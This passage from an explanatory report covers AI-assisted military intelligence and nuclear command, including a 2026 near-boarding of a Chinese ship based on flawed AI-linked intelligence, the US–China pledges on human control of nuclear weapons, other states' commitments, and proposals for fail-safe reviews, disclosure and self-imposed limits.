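Much about the case remains uncertain. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many later articles repeat CNN's account, so they aren't separate evidence for it, and some add mistakes. For example,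 Slashdot's headline, *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), puts the event in September, when CNN published the story, instead of the spring.

Opinions differ on how close the incident came to war. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) went further, writing that this use of AI could have led to human extinction. He criticized the technology industry for worrying about rogue AI while ignoring a danger under direct human supervision. He is right that nothing in this incident required rogue AI. But a boarding is several decisions away from a nuclear exchange, and The Maritime Executive's expectation of "a significant diplomatic incident" seems more accurate.

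The United States made a similar mistake in 1993, when it accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. The case shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without using a chatbot. In 2026, AI seems to have reduced the effort it took for one analyst to turn a wrong guess into a finished report.

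Officials in the Middle East had time to re-examine the evidence on one ship, but in the information overload that Slovic and Lin fear, a false report like this one might be among dozens that nobody has time to check.

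## Pledges and proposals to keep humans in control

Field's 2019 articles reported on whether a machine should be able to order a nuclear launch. The governments that have since taken a position all say it should not, including the United States and China, which made their first joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024. These governments have said much less about software that advises the person giving the order.

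### The American and Chinese statements

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI, but they made no pledge about nuclear weapons. American officials kept pressing for one. Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reports that Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American commitment.

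Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before.

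A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, Donald Trump had not rescinded the statement. Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed on "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concluded from the two governments' accounts that they meant different things by the term. In Washington in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

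The Washington summit produced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for handling AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After a mistake like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, one side could use the channel to quickly tell the other that it had acted on a false report. But the White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, also warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

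Trump and Xi reached the newest understanding in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not mention nuclear weapons in his account, which was reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording covers more kinds of military action than the Lima statement but requires less, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The near-boarding would have met Bessent's standard, because people were involved throughout. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

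### What other nuclear-armed states have promised

The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, collects these commitments in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They cover different parts of the path from warning to launch:

| Government | Commitment | Part of the process |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France (2022) | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Information, decision, execution |
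| Britain (2022) | Human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", whatever AI it uses | Weapons in general |
| United States and China (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Decision |
| China (2025) | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems | Weapons in general |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | Unspecified |
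| India (2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control | Decision |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Decision |

Pakistan and the three Western powers also endorsed a 2024 document from a summit in Seoul that uses the longer wording about informing and executing decisions. Israel and North Korea are not on the association's list.

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) traced the Lima sentence to the 2022 joint American, British and French document. China accepted only the part about the decision itself. The most important omission is the word "informing", because no other omitted word covers warning data and advice.

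Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considers human control an important constraint on weapons with AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the grounds that they have no clear definition in international law. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also found little clarity about what governments mean by "human control" and "human in the loop". Unlike Russia, SIPRI treats this as a problem for governments to solve rather than a reason to leave the terms out.

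### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration kept this policy, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing such decisions in a report for the May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared more narrowly that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. This principle does not cover the information behind those decisions.

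These rules are stricter than the Pentagon's general directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not always require a person to approve an attack. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is in the loop if a weapon needs a human operator to select targets and authorize an attack on them. That definition works for a missile battery, but it is much less clear how it applies to a program that selects which radar readings an officer sees.

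Meanwhile, the command in charge of American nuclear forces is using more AI. Its commander told Congress in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while remaining subordinate to humans. A year later his successor said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, and described using them to analyse large streams of data. Both statements describe uses that the definition covers poorly, though neither describes a breach of the policy.

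### A human order based on filtered information

Suppose sensors pick up a possible attack during a war scare. One program merges the satellite and radar data, discards readings it classes as noise, and reports an attack with 97 percent confidence. An officer who sees only the merged data confirms the report. A second program ranks the possible responses by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. The president has seven minutes to decide, reads the top few options, and picks the first. Officers send the order, and crews turn the launch keys.

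This launch satisfies the Lima statement because a person made the decision. But if the discarded readings revealed a sensor fault, nobody who could have stopped the launch saw them. The second program ranked waiting for better evidence last because waiting would have destroyed no enemy missiles.

It is less certain whether American policy was followed. An officer did help inform the president by approving the merged picture. That satisfies the policy if being "in the loop" only means approving a result, but not if it means being able to examine the evidence and reject the result. In practice, the officer was closer to being "on the loop", able to interrupt an automated process that doesn't need human approval. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly writes that it isn't clear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments or have no time to do without them. In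 2024, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* concluded that none of the main international efforts on military AI dealt adequately with decision support.

Merged warning data and ready-made lists of options are arguably nothing new, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who rejected automated launch in 2019, partly agrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he wrote that some of AI's effects might not differ much from what came before. But he worries that small errors will compound as they pass through many connected systems, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are reading. An engineer can read a fixed rule, and an adviser can ask a planner why one option is at the top, but a machine-learning system may not be able to explain its ranking reliably, especially in seven minutes.

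The Lima wording also leaves unclear when a human must make the decision. A government with a system like the one Lowther described could argue that a human controlled the decision by making it in advance. The American wording rules this out more clearly, because it also requires human involvement when the order is carried out.

### Verification, and the value of a weak pledge

Governments can check limits on missiles because missiles are large and few. According to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers and could monitor a freeze on that number with their own satellites and other intelligence. Satellites can't show whether a computer in a bunker waits for a person's approval. To check that, an inspector would have to examine some of a country's most secret software, and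 its government would reasonably fear that the inspector might find a way to attack the system. The inspection would be valid only until the next software update. It also couldn't establish whether the officer who approves a warning thinks about it or just presses the button.

This is a good reason to expect the Lima statement to constrain little, but a weaker reason to dismiss it. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* said the United States had worked for a couple of years to get the sentence from China. The speaker would not call it an agreement, but considered it a win in the history of US-Chinese arms control because the same sentence appeared in both countries' accounts, which showed a shared intent.

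A public promise also gives officials inside each government something to cite against a colleague who proposes automated launch. It gives diplomats a starting point on a subject where neither side has to give up a weapon. Even Washington does not always include such wording. Shanahan notes that the State Department's draft declaration on responsible military AI included a line on human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

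The pledge is probably most useful with governments that already see no advantage in automated launch, and those governments need it least. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack could break it in secret.

### Stronger proposals

Shanahan's first proposal is for American national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports the development of nuclear options. The commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship had no such notice. In the example above, the president would learn from the disclosure that a program had ranked the list, but not whether the ranking was any good, and would have little time to find out.

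Shanahan therefore wants most of the work done before a crisis. Military and intelligence leaders, with help from companies and universities, would study how AI affects every system that could influence a nuclear decision, including conventional sensors and intelligence networks. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, so the job is large. Testers would try to make the systems fail, people would set firm limits on AI agents, and the government would prohibit some uses if the combined risk proved too high. He still expects AI to be valuable in warhead design and weapon safety, but concedes that no current model or simulation can capture how the whole system would behave in a real crisis.

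The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how its nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Reviewers who don't answer to a system's operators are more likely to report problems. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that these assumptions may no longer hold with AI. An AI system can also change a great deal between reviews, so a government would need a rule about which updates require a new review.

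Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's executive director, goes furthest. In his July 2026 speech, he proposed that states keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and not use AI-assisted software to select targets, either in war plans or during a nuclear war. The ban on targeting software would keep the ranked list from reaching the president. Disconnection would guard against a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but it would not have helped in the example, where the software was never connected to the missiles and people passed its conclusion up to the president.

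Kimball also wants governments to report regularly to a standing group of experts on their use of AI in nuclear command. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he also proposed independent audits. He would prefer a binding agreement, because a new president can change a national policy. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that a conference of Nobel laureates and other experts in Rome similarly called in July for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as reckless.

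The prospects for a treaty are poor. The last one limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and that spring the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers an approach better suited to these conditions. Its five principles include recognizing how hard it is to verify restrictions on AI, managing risks through self-imposed limits, and using AI to improve human oversight.

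Self-imposed limits make particular sense for false alarms. If the United States forbids its officers to confirm an attack without seeing the underlying sensor data, it is safer from its own errors whether or not Russia adopts the same rule. The limit does not protect it from Russian errors, which is the best argument for continuing to seek an agreement. To support oversight, the officer's display could include a program that searches for evidence against an alarm, such as a fault that two sensors share.

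Lin's principles also cover a country's broader nuclear posture. On posture, Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would probably help the president in the example more than any rule about software, because it would give the president time to ask for the discarded readings. It may also be the hardest of the proposals to win support for, because waiting puts the missiles in their silos at risk.
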